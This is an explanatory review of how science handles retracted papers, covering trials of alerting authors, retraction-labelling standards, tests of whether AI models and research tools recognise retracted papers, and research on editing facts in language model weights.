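*Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reports a randomized trial of 15,921 retracted papers from PubMed, all published since 2000. For 7,958 randomly chosen papers, the RetractoBot program emailed authors who had cited them and whose addresses were public. It sent no emails about the other 7,963. In January and February 2024, RetractoBot sent 246,749 emails to working addresses, about 31 for each paper in the email group.

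The team then waited three months, so that articles already in press would not distort the results, and counted new citations of the retracted papers for a year. After removing outliers, they compared 7,939 papers with 7,943. (The abstract calls these numbers "citations", but they are almost certainly papers, since they fall just short of the original group sizes.)

The emails made no detectable difference. The citation rate differed by −0.007 between the groups (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041). The abstract does not give the unit. If the figure is on the logarithmic scale usual for such statistical models, the interval rules out a fall of more than about 5%. If it means citations per paper, the largest reduction in the interval would be about one citation for every 18 papers. Either way, a large effect is very unlikely.

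Yet 80.6% of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question in the email had not known about any of the retractions it listed. These respondents may not be typical, because there was only about one response for every 16 emails, and people surprised by the news may have been more likely to answer. Still, it seems unlikely that most recipients already knew. Of the 482 people who sent substantive comments, 58% were positive about the project.

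Many people learned of a retraction without any visible change in citations, plausibly because the trial emailed authors who had already cited the paper but counted new citations by anyone. A scientist who had never cited the paper got no email, and someone who had cited it once may never have needed it again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past citers write 10% of a paper's new citations and the email persuades half of them to stop. Total citations would fall by only 5%, which is about the largest drop the trial's result allows. The email could therefore have had a large effect on the people who read it but only a small effect on total citations.

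The design may have hidden some of the effect in another way. The computer randomised papers, not people, so an author could have cited papers in both groups. An email about one retracted paper might have prompted her to check all her references and stop citing papers in the control group too. Some recipients probably did nothing, since people can keep relying on an error even after reading the correction.

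DeVito and colleagues suggest that alerts in reference software may already be reducing citations, leaving less room for the emails to reduce them further. This is possible, but 80.6% of the respondents had missed the news despite such alerts. The team plans to check for an effect over a longer period. The result is strong evidence against mass emails as a way to reduce total citations within a year. Finding out whether individual authors change their habits would require following the people who received the emails.

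### Emailing the authors of reviews and guidelines

The other trial tested whether people would correct work they had already published. In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues began with 27 retracted clinical trials by the bone researchers Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto, mostly on preventing fractures. Journals had published the trials between 1997 and 2012 and retracted them years later. The team found 88 systematic reviews and guidelines that had used the trials as evidence without acknowledging the retractions.

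Two assessors judged each publication independently, and a third settled disagreements. They thought that removing the retracted trials would probably change the findings of 45 of the 88 publications, including the direction of a finding in 39. That share is high partly because few other researchers had run comparable trials. By August 2021, guidelines and position statements had in turn cited the 88 publications 213 times.

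Two of the publications were dealt with before the emails went out, so the team wrote about the other 86. For each one, the team chose at random whether to email only the contact author or up to three authors, and whether to copy in the journal's editor. The emails were far more specific than a standard alert, listing the retracted trials and attaching a copy of the recipient's own article with the references to those trials highlighted. If nobody answered, the team sent up to two reminders.

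They received replies about 44 of the 86 publications. Emailing several authors brought replies for 63% of publications, compared with 40% when only the contact author got the email. Copying in the editor made no difference. Neither step led to more corrections, and after a year only nine publications had been publicly corrected: three by a notice, five by a published letter and one by retraction. Five of the nine original articles did not link to the notice or letter, so their readers would not have seen it.

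Authors were no more likely to act when the retracted trials mattered more to their conclusions, but with only nine corrections, the email trial could easily have missed such a difference. Every publication got at least one email, so the email trial compared ways of telling people and can't show how many would have acted anyway. Probably few would have, since no author or editor who replied had been planning a correction before the email came. Avenell and colleagues also cite a preprint by Kataoka and colleagues, who looked at 148 reviews and guidelines that had included trials that were later retracted. Only eight had been corrected, three of them because of Avenell's emails.

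The replies help explain why so little happened. For 12 publications, the authors said the retractions had little or no effect on their conclusions, although the assessors expected a substantial effect on three of these. Authors considered five articles too old to revisit, though other scientists were still citing four of them. In three cases, the authors lacked the resources to redo the analysis. One contact author, whose guideline had more than 1,500 citations, asked to be taken off the mailing list. Four contact authors had already known about retractions affecting their work but had said nothing publicly. Another four asked what they should do, and the team could only reply that no official guidance existed and suggest that they publish a notice.

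Two of the reviews had appeared in journals that had themselves retracted one of the Sato and Iwamoto trials, but neither journal had corrected its review.

Most of these authors did nothing in public even after receiving a personal message with the exact references marked, so a missing notice can't be the whole problem. Avenell and colleagues doubt that automated emails, which would be less detailed, could do more to get old articles corrected. They propose that publishers mark any review that depends on a retracted trial, and keep the mark until the review's authors have explained whether its conclusions still hold. Such a mark can warn readers even if the authors never reply. The Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews, already adds similar editorial notes.

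### Repairs to the system

The NISO recommended practice on retractions tries to stop databases losing track of a paper's status. A working group of 26 people from publishers, databases, libraries and other organisations spent two years on it, according to Retraction Watch's *How you can help improve the visibility of retractions* (2024). Besides labelling the title and notifying databases, NISO asks publishers to:

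- stamp the PDF as retracted, with the date at the top of every page;
- make the notice free to read;
- put the new status in a form that computers can process;
- tell those responsible for preprints and, if feasible, for articles that rely heavily on the paper, such as meta-analyses.

Some of the details address specific database errors. The colon in "RETRACTED:" distinguishes a retracted paper from a dental article about retracted teeth. The practice also warns against giving a retraction notice the same identifier as the paper, which makes them hard for a computer to tell apart, and against deleting a retracted paper's record instead of updating it.

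NISO's practice, published in June 2024, is voluntary and leaves decisions about dependent articles to the people responsible for those articles. Its effect is still unknown. Bakker's team tested eight databases in August 2024, too soon for much to have changed, so their results are more useful as a baseline for a later comparison. OpenAIRE's missing field shows that at least one large service had not fully adopted the practice by October 2026.

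Access to the data has improved more clearly. In September 2023 Crossref acquired Retraction Watch's database and made it public (Information Today, *Crossref acquired Retraction Watch data to open it for the scientific community*, 2023). Retraction Watch still maintains the list, which had grown to more than 65,000 retractions by May 2026. Grohmann, Acuna and Bero, in *Developing Methods for Identifying Retracted Studies affecting Systematic Reviews*, call it the most comprehensive source of its kind. Anyone who runs a journal, database or software can now check references against it, but people get no warning from the list until someone builds it into a tool they use.

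The most promising place to warn scientists about retractions is the reference manager, the program they use to store papers and insert citations into their own articles. Zotero and EndNote can flag a paper that a journal retracts after the user has saved it. They check the paper's status and can warn the user just before she cites it. Some library search tools, such as LibKey, show a warning before the reader opens a retracted paper.

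Reference managers still miss many retracted papers. In the test of 43,544 retracted papers, EndNote and Zotero rarely identified more than 64% of those available from a given database. Specially designed searches did much better, and the best found 75% to 97%. Incomplete records may explain some of the misses, because a program can't match a paper to the list if the record lacks the right identifier. All the methods did worst on records from PsycINFO and one version of Embase, which fits this explanation.

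The test measured whether the software raised a flag, not whether anyone changed a citation because of it, so DeVito and colleagues' suggestion that the alerts are already working remains untested. Unlike RetractoBot's emails, an alert can reach a scientist who is about to cite the paper for the first time. But it can't help an author who types in a reference copied from someone else's article, and it does nothing for a review already in print.

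## Do AI models know which papers have been retracted?

AI models usually fail to recognise a retracted paper when they rely on their weights alone. In one test, three models each identified fewer than a fifth of 161 widely publicised retractions. Chatbots that search the web can do better, though the free ones researchers tested in 2025 still made frequent mistakes. A scientist who reads only a chatbot's summary also doesn't see the publisher's retraction label on the paper.

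### Why a model can learn the paper but not the retraction

A model learns a statement more reliably when many documents in its training data repeat it. A well-known finding appears in the paper, in news reports and in hundreds of later articles, while the retraction notice may appear only once. Hsiao and Schneider found that later articles rarely mention the retraction, so they do little to correct this imbalance.

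The notice is also often a separate document. *Nature* and *The BMJ*, for example, publish notices as separate articles that link to the paper, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). A human reader can follow the link, but the two documents may be far apart in a model's training data, with nothing to make the model connect them. Copies of the paper on preprint servers and other websites may carry no notice.

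Connecting a paper to its retraction is even harder for a model when someone asks about a finding without naming the paper. If a user asks whether green coffee extract reduces obesity, a claim from a retracted study, the model has to link the claim to the study and then the study to its retraction. Researchers call this a two-hop question because the answer depends on joining two facts. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 published tests of language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Newer models had less trouble with two-hop questions, but still had some.

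Finally, a model's training data stops at a cutoff date, so its weights can't reflect later retractions. This explains few of the failures in the tests below, because most of those tests used papers that journals had retracted well before the cutoff.

### Tests without a web search

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, chose 217 papers that had drawn heavy attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because a model was most likely to have learned about problems with well-known papers. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. The team gave ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each paper's title and abstract 30 times, each time asking it to rate the quality of the research on the four-star scale used in Britain's national research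 assessment.

None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. For 73% of the papers, the average score fell between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Only eight of the 217 papers first drew serious criticism after the model's training cutoff.

The team also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and the model gave those papers average scores of 1.01 and 1.13. The low scores may mean that the model can recognize a retraction when given the notice, but a notice contains no research, so it would probably have scored badly anyway.

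The team had asked about quality, so the model might have had information about a retraction that it didn't include in its answers. A second experiment was closer to ordinary use. The team took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the answers described the claim as true, partly true or consistent with research, and only 1% described it as false.

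Some of those positive answers may have been correct, because a retracted paper can reach a true conclusion. But at least one was wrong, since the model endorsed a claim about the earliest known species of cheetah that was based on a forged fossil and a paper retracted in 2012. The model was more cautious about prominent health topics. Three of the five claims that it doubted every time concerned COVID-19. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that it had either been trained on a lot of text about the pandemic or been given special safeguards.

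Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, then put the question directly. He took the 161 papers from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the cutoff of any model in the test. He gave the title and abstract of each to three open-weight models with no web access and asked whether the paper had been retracted:

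- OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 (18%);
- Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%);
- DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match. The models had evidently learned about a few of the retractions, though seldom in any detail. When a model correctly identified a retraction and gave detailed reasons, the reasons were usually wrong. For instance, Gemma 3 gave data fabrication as the reason a journal had retracted a paper on superconductors, but the reason in the official notice was that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

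The models often explained a "no" by saying that the title and abstract gave no sign of a retraction. They had apparently searched the supplied text instead of drawing on their training. Thelwall may have encouraged this by telling them to answer "from its title and abstract". Another prompt might have brought out more, so the 12% to 18% measures what users would get from this question, not everything the weights contain. The result also doesn't cover chatbots that search the web.

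The models rarely claimed that a sound paper had been retracted. Thelwall tested them on about 34,000 articles from eight journals and got 28 false claims of retraction among nearly 49,000 usable answers when he supplied titles and abstracts. When he supplied full texts, he got 55, though almost half of the answers were missing or in the wrong format. Some false claims came with an invented retraction notice, including one that named a journal, listed the papers supposedly copied and cited COPE's guidelines.

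Even this low error rate causes trouble, because few papers are retracted. Suppose, with an invented share, that 20 of 10,000 papers have been retracted. At the models' average rates, they would correctly identify 3 of the 20 and falsely accuse about 6 of the others:

20 × 0.15 = 3

9,980 × 0.0006 ≈ 6

Two out of three accusations would therefore be wrong, and less famous retractions would probably be harder to recognise. Thelwall concludes that users can safely ignore such claims. When he asked the models to look for clear errors in the articles' methods, they reported some in most of the articles, so looking for flaws can't make up for not knowing about a retraction.

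### Guilt by association

Chatbots may wrongly label many more papers as retracted when given the authors' names. Konradin Metze, a researcher at the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and his colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else on Retraction Watch's list. Another 50 were unretracted papers by Boldt, and the other 32 were by different people named J. Boldt.

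Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that the chatbots in Metze's study identified, on average, fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of papers by his namesakes as retracted. Thelwall left out authors' names, and his models flagged fewer than 0.2% of sound papers. The studies used different models and prompts, but the contrast suggests that Metze's chatbots judged papers partly by the author's reputation.

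Three months later, Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots with the original prompt and a shorter one. The answers had changed, and some now described a paper as "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. It could save a reader some work, but only if most sound papers received no such warning.

### Tests of tools that search

Many products now use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which they search for documents and then have a model write an answer from what they find. Some search the open web, while others, sold to researchers, search a database of papers.

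In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. A tool succeeded on a paper only if it got all five answers right. The table shows how many of the 15 papers each tool succeeded on.

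| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Retracted papers in topic overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

With only 15 papers, a difference of one or two between tools means little. A tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" without saying it was retracted. It did get credit for leaving a retracted paper out of an overview, even if it had failed to find the paper. When the team repeated each question, the rating changed for about 3% of ChatGPT 4's answers and 25% of those from Consensus.

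The three worst performers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, are all made for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on databases that aren't regularly updated with new retractions, but say they could not determine the cause of the failures. Stade and Williams say the cause was poor records, not weak models, but the test can't establish that.

Small tests by Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, suggest that AI tools can miss a retraction either because their records don't show it or because they leave it out of the answer. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tried several tools on a famous retraction and then on one that had drawn almost no comment. A research tool called Undermind mentioned a retraction when its record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, and missed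 it when the record did not. Another tool, scite, summarised a paper without a warning even though its own search page marked the paper as retracted.

Ai2 Scholar QA, one of the research tools, explained the famous retraction well, perhaps because other articles discussed it, but summarised the obscure paper as if it had not been retracted. OpenAI's and Google's "deep research" modes, which search the open web at length, found a Retraction Watch post about the obscure paper and reported the retraction. Two papers are too few to rank the products, but they show that a web search can find a notice that is missing from a tool's own database.

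### Newer models

All these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so their results may already be out of date. Queen and Zou found that 44% of the published findings they retested had largely disappeared in newer models. In 2023, for example, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied in short literature reviews were fake, while recent models rarely invent one. But these models may still miss retractions, because a retracted paper is real and will pass a check that only confirms a reference exists.

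Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of late-2026 models on retracted papers. The closest evidence is two examples from October 2026 in McIntosh and Agrawal's *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (2026). They asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, and it recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant", though the journal had retracted it in 2017. When they asked about the protein TIGIT and the immune system, it recommended a 2015 paper that the journal had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. McIntosh and Agrawal don't give the model version or say whether it searched the web. Two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that ChatGPT still sometimes recommended retracted papers.

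Chatbots have similar trouble with corrections outside science. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online. The chatbots repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its fact-checks.

### What a live check can fix

A tool can avoid relying on the model's memory by checking every paper against a current list of retractions. It reads each paper's identifier, looks it up in a source such as Retraction Watch's database, and removes or labels the retracted papers before the model writes its answer. A retraction added to the list today can affect answers the same day. This works even if the notice was rare or separate from the paper, because the identifier connects them.

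Better retraction data seem to have helped Consensus cite far fewer retracted papers. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked four AI research tools questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 Scholar QA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then began to use retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When MIT Technology Review repeated the test in August, Consensus cited 5. Other changes to the product could have contributed, but such a large drop in two months is hard to explain without the new data.

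Checking a paper against a retraction database only catches the retractions listed there, and the databases differ from one another. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, does not call even its database comprehensive, because keeping it accurate takes manual work. A check also misses faulty papers that no journal has retracted, such as a trial still under investigation.

The software also needs to identify the paper. Tay uploaded a PDF of a retracted paper to several chatbots and research tools, and they summarised it without a warning. Most gave no warning even when the PDF had a large "RETRACTED" stamp across the page. He recommends that tools extract the identifier from an uploaded file and look it up. This should work for most published PDFs, but an early draft on an author's website may have a different identifier or none.

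If a model states from memory that a treatment works, without citing a paper, the claim is harder to check because the software has nothing to look up. The claim may also come from a sound article that repeated a retracted result, as happened with the falsified omega-3 trial, and checking that article's own status would show no problem. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking answers after the model has written them because, they argue, nobody can remove retracted information from a trained model. Researchers who work on model editing study whether developers can change a fact in the weights, but checking the answer doesn't depend on that.

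Developers must also decide what to do with a retracted paper once they find it. Tay suggests leaving such papers out of searches by default, as Scopus AI does. If a user wants them, ordinary software should add the word "retracted" to each citation, so that the warning doesn't depend on the model repeating it. Leaving them out is safer for someone looking for medical evidence, but it would frustrate a historian studying the Wakefield affair. It would also hide sound data in papers that journals retracted for reasons unrelated to the data. If the retraction notice gives a reason, including it in the warning lets the reader decide.

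*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score to encourage developers to make these checks. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) is about AI systems that carry out research, and it defines the score as:

$$R_a = 1 - \frac{\text{retracted papers cited as support without a warning}}{\text{all citations that support a claim}}$$

A system that supports its claims with 50 citations, one of them to a retracted paper with no warning, scores 0.98. The score is easy to compute from public data, and a system doesn't lose points for discussing a retraction. But most subjects have few retracted papers, so a system that never checks for retractions would still score close to 1 on most questions. The score is therefore informative mainly in fields where retractions are common, according to the proposal. Stem-cell research may be one such field. A 2025 study there by Yao and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek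 and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted articles in their answers.

Another weakness of the score is that a system can repeat retracted findings without citing anything and still get a perfect 1, because the full formula sets the denominator to 1 when there are no supporting citations. Developers would need to combine the score with a test of the claims themselves, like Thelwall's 61 questions.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

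Errors can pass from papers into models, and people can then carry them into new papers. The best-known suspected case is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is common in laboratories.

A Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a 2022 paper and posted a comment about it that November, according to Retraction Watch (2025). Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, searched for the phrase and found it in other papers. He suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" was directly opposite "electron microscopy", so a computer reading straight across the page would join them.

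In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two scanned papers from the 1950s in which the columns had run together. They also found it in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, for which they offered a separate explanation. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a small slip could replace one with the other.

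They then tested whether AI models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase.

These results show that some models had learned the phrase and that journals had printed it. The prompts came from the papers where the phrase originated, so the results don't show how often a model would produce it in ordinary use. Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about different models' training data and inferred that the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a vast collection of web pages. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training data for outsiders to confirm this.

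The evidence is weakest for the link from the models back to the papers. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, which is consistent with authors using AI to write. But a translation slip can produce it without any AI, and most of the articles that Magazinov found had authors from Iran. When the publisher MDPI corrected one paper, it changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy", as one would expect from a slip in Farsi. Models may well have helped to spread the phrase, but nobody has shown that a model put it into any particular paper.

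Publishers disagreed about what to do. Springer Nature retracted the 2022 paper over several concerns, including nonstandard phrases and compromised peer review. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

Correcting the papers did not change the models that had already learned the phrase. A developer could delete every document that contains it before training the next model, but that would also delete the articles explaining that it is nonsense. Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil" and suggest that it may now be permanent. But their evidence includes no models released after 2024, and later ones may have learned from the many articles about the mistake.

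## Can a wrong fact be edited out of a model?

Researchers can change a model's answer to a chosen question by altering a small part of its weights. The best methods of 2026 can make hundreds of thousands of such changes without destroying the model. But edited models often miss the consequences of a new fact, and they lose facts that nobody meant to change. Early tests missed many of these failures. In a large 2025 comparison, looking up the right answer when a question is asked worked much better than editing.

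### How ROME rewrites one fact

To edit a fact, a developer first needs to know where in the weights it is. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and recorded its internal activity. They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the original activity at a single point, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

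Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single internal state in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject.

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats part of one such layer as a memory. The memory is a grid of weights, $W$. When the model reads "Space Needle", it produces a list of numbers called a key, $k$. Multiplying the key by the grid gives another list, the value $v = Wk$, which later layers use to arrive at "Seattle". To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes $W$ so that the same key returns a different value. This takes three steps:

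1. **Find the key.** ROME runs the subject's name through the model after 50 short random openings and averages the resulting keys. The average is $k_*$.
2. **Find the new value.** ROME searches for a value, $v_*$, that would make the model answer "Paris". The search penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.
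3. **Change the weights** so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$.

The third step uses this formula:

$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

- $W$ and $W'$ are the weights before and after the edit.
- $k_*$ is the subject's key, and $v_*$ is the value it should now return.
- $C$ summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. If $K$ is a grid with those keys as its columns, then $C = KK^{T}$. Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text. $C^{-1}$ is its inverse.
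- $T$ turns a column of numbers into a row. A row times a column gives a single number.
- $\Lambda$ is the change the value needs, $v_* - Wk_*$, divided by a single number that makes the edit fit exactly.

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ cancels the division and leaves $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which is $v_*$. Many other changes to $W$ would also produce $v_*$, but the formula gives the one that disturbs the memory's other values least overall.

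### Why an edit reaches other facts

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show a side effect. In this invented example, $C$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any key it multiplies unchanged, and $k_*$ is (1, 0). The formula then divides by 1, so $\Lambda$ is $v_* - Wk_*$. If the key used to return (3, 1) and should now return (5, 1), $\Lambda$ is (2, 0).

Suppose another fact has the key (0.6, 0.8). Its value changes by $\Lambda$ times:

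(1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.8) = 0.6

The other fact receives 60% of the change, so its value moves by (1.2, 0). The value of a fact with the key (0, 1) would not move at all. How far a value moves depends on how closely its key points in the same direction as the edited fact's key, and unrelated facts can have similar keys.

$C$ protects keys that were common in the Wikipedia sample at the expense of rare ones. Suppose the sample contained (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.6, 0.8) nine times. The resulting $C$ reduces the share of the change that reaches (0.6, 0.8) from 60% to about 9%. But the key (0, 1), which was unaffected before, now receives 64% of the change in the opposite direction.

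Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, found a similar pattern in real models. They measured how closely a model's internal representations of two facts point in the same direction, on a scale where the two keys in the example would score 0.6. They then edited one fact of each pair and measured how much the model's output on the other changed. In 1,000 pairs, the more closely the representations aligned before the edit, the larger the side effect tended to be. The rank correlations were between 0.70 and 0.92 across three models and five editing methods, where 1 would be a perfect match. The effect can cross subjects, so an edit about politics may alter an answer about music.

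Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of side effects. This tends to raise a correlation, so randomly chosen pairs would probably give lower correlations. Even so, a developer could use the measure before an edit to decide which other facts to check afterwards.

### The usual tests

Researchers usually test three things after an edit:

- **Success:** the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit.
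- **Paraphrase:** it also gives the new answer when the question is reworded.
- **Effect on unrelated facts:** its other answers stay the same.

Meng and colleagues built a benchmark called CounterFact for these tests. It contains 21,919 false statements, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. They used false statements because a model is unlikely to believe them already, so a change in its answer must come from the edit. To look for side effects, they asked about subjects that shared the original answer, such as other places in Seattle. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each tested separately:

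| | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuned models learned the new fact but also applied it to neighbouring subjects. ROME largely avoided this, but the test compares only the probabilities of the old and new answers. A model passes if it assigns Paris a higher probability than Seattle, even if it would have written something else. Fifteen volunteers who read text from edited models found ROME's output somewhat less fluent than the output from a cautious form of fine-tuning, a flaw that the automatic scores had not shown.

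### From one fact to thousands

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store facts, not as a practical repair tool. It edits one fact at a time and in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. After a single edit, the model may therefore still produce the old fact when prompted in the other direction.

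MEMIT, which Meng, Bau and others introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), makes many edits at once by changing several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires each new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best overall fit for a whole batch. This let MEMIT handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. But neither method was safe to use repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when researchers edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, one fact after another, its recall of neighbouring facts steadily worsened under both methods.

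AlphaEdit, a 2025 method by Fang and colleagues, tries to prevent this by removing the part of each update that would affect a chosen set of keys. In the two-number example, protecting (0.6, 0.8) means replacing the row (1, 0) in the update with (1, −0.75). The edited key still receives the full change, and the protected key receives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. (AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, which this example leaves out.) The key (0, 1) now receives 75% of the change in the opposite direction. Protecting that key too would make any edit impossible. Real layers have many more dimensions, but protecting enough keys can still rule out any edit.

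Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and confirmed that about 99% of edits succeeded after 2,000 had been made. After 5,000 edits, success was between 48% and 49% on all four models they tested. The test checks which of two answers the model rates as likelier, so random guessing would score about 50%. At 10,000 edits, one model, GPT-J, was back at 98%, and they could not tell whether the recovery was real or a fault in the test. Over 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1.

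AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because their layers are structured differently from what it assumes. A more basic worry is that edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, when the success scores were excellent. Suresh and Hariharan found a bug in the software that produced the text, but fixing it did not help, so the edits themselves may be the cause.

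### Why laboratory scores were too high

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits in a way closer to ordinary use. They took 19,249 questions from three standard question sets, found the ones that each model got wrong, edited in the right answers and asked again. Six editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, corrected an average of 38.5% of the wrong answers from Llama 2 7B, compared with success rates of about 96% on the usual tests.

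The new questions were only slightly harder than the old ones. When Yang and colleagues applied their realistic test to CounterFact, average success fell from 96.5% to 55.7%, and on another older benchmark, ZsRE, it fell from 95.6% to 43.8%. They traced the inflated scores to four habits in earlier testing:

- **Testers repeated the wording of the edit.** Real users add instructions and context, and the edited answer often didn't survive them.
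- **Testers gave the model the right answer as it went along.** A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Under a procedure called *teacher forcing*, the test replaces whatever the model has written so far with the correct text before asking for the next token. A model that starts with the wrong name is put back on track.
- **Testers cut the answer off at the length of the correct one.** Anything wrong that the model would have written next disappeared.
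- **Testers gave credit for partly correct answers.**

Cutting answers off made an especially large difference. In a test on Llama 3 8B, 95.4% of ROME's edits passed when the test cut the answer off, but only 47.8% passed when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, then kept repeating his name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, wrongly replied that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

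These results came from single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. A developer who corrects errors as they come in would make one edit on top of another. When Yang and colleagues did this with 1,000 edits, success under the realistic test averaged 9.3% across three models and the six methods. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, reached 40.5%, and the other five averaged about 3%. (The text of the paper gives 9.3% as the average without FT-M, but its table shows that the figure includes it.)

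Even FT-M did not succeed, because it scored only about 9% on keeping unrelated answers intact. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, kept every unrelated answer intact, but only about 2% of its edits worked. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but no method reached 30% in the batch tests. Batching is also awkward for a developer who learns about errors one at a time.

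### Too little change and too much

Correcting one fact usually affects others. If a footballer changes clubs, the model should also update the facts that depend on his club, such as the league he plays in, but leave his nationality unchanged. An edit can therefore fail by leaving a consequence unchanged or by changing a fact that should have stayed the same.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both failures in GPT-J. On average across five editing methods, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. All these facts were closely related to the edited one, so the second figure does not mean that a single edit corrupts most of the facts a model has learned.

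AlphaEdit damaged 71.2% of the facts it should have left alone, the worst result of the methods compared, although it is designed to protect existing knowledge. A likely reason is that it protects only a sample of keys chosen in advance, which may not include the neighbours of a particular edit.

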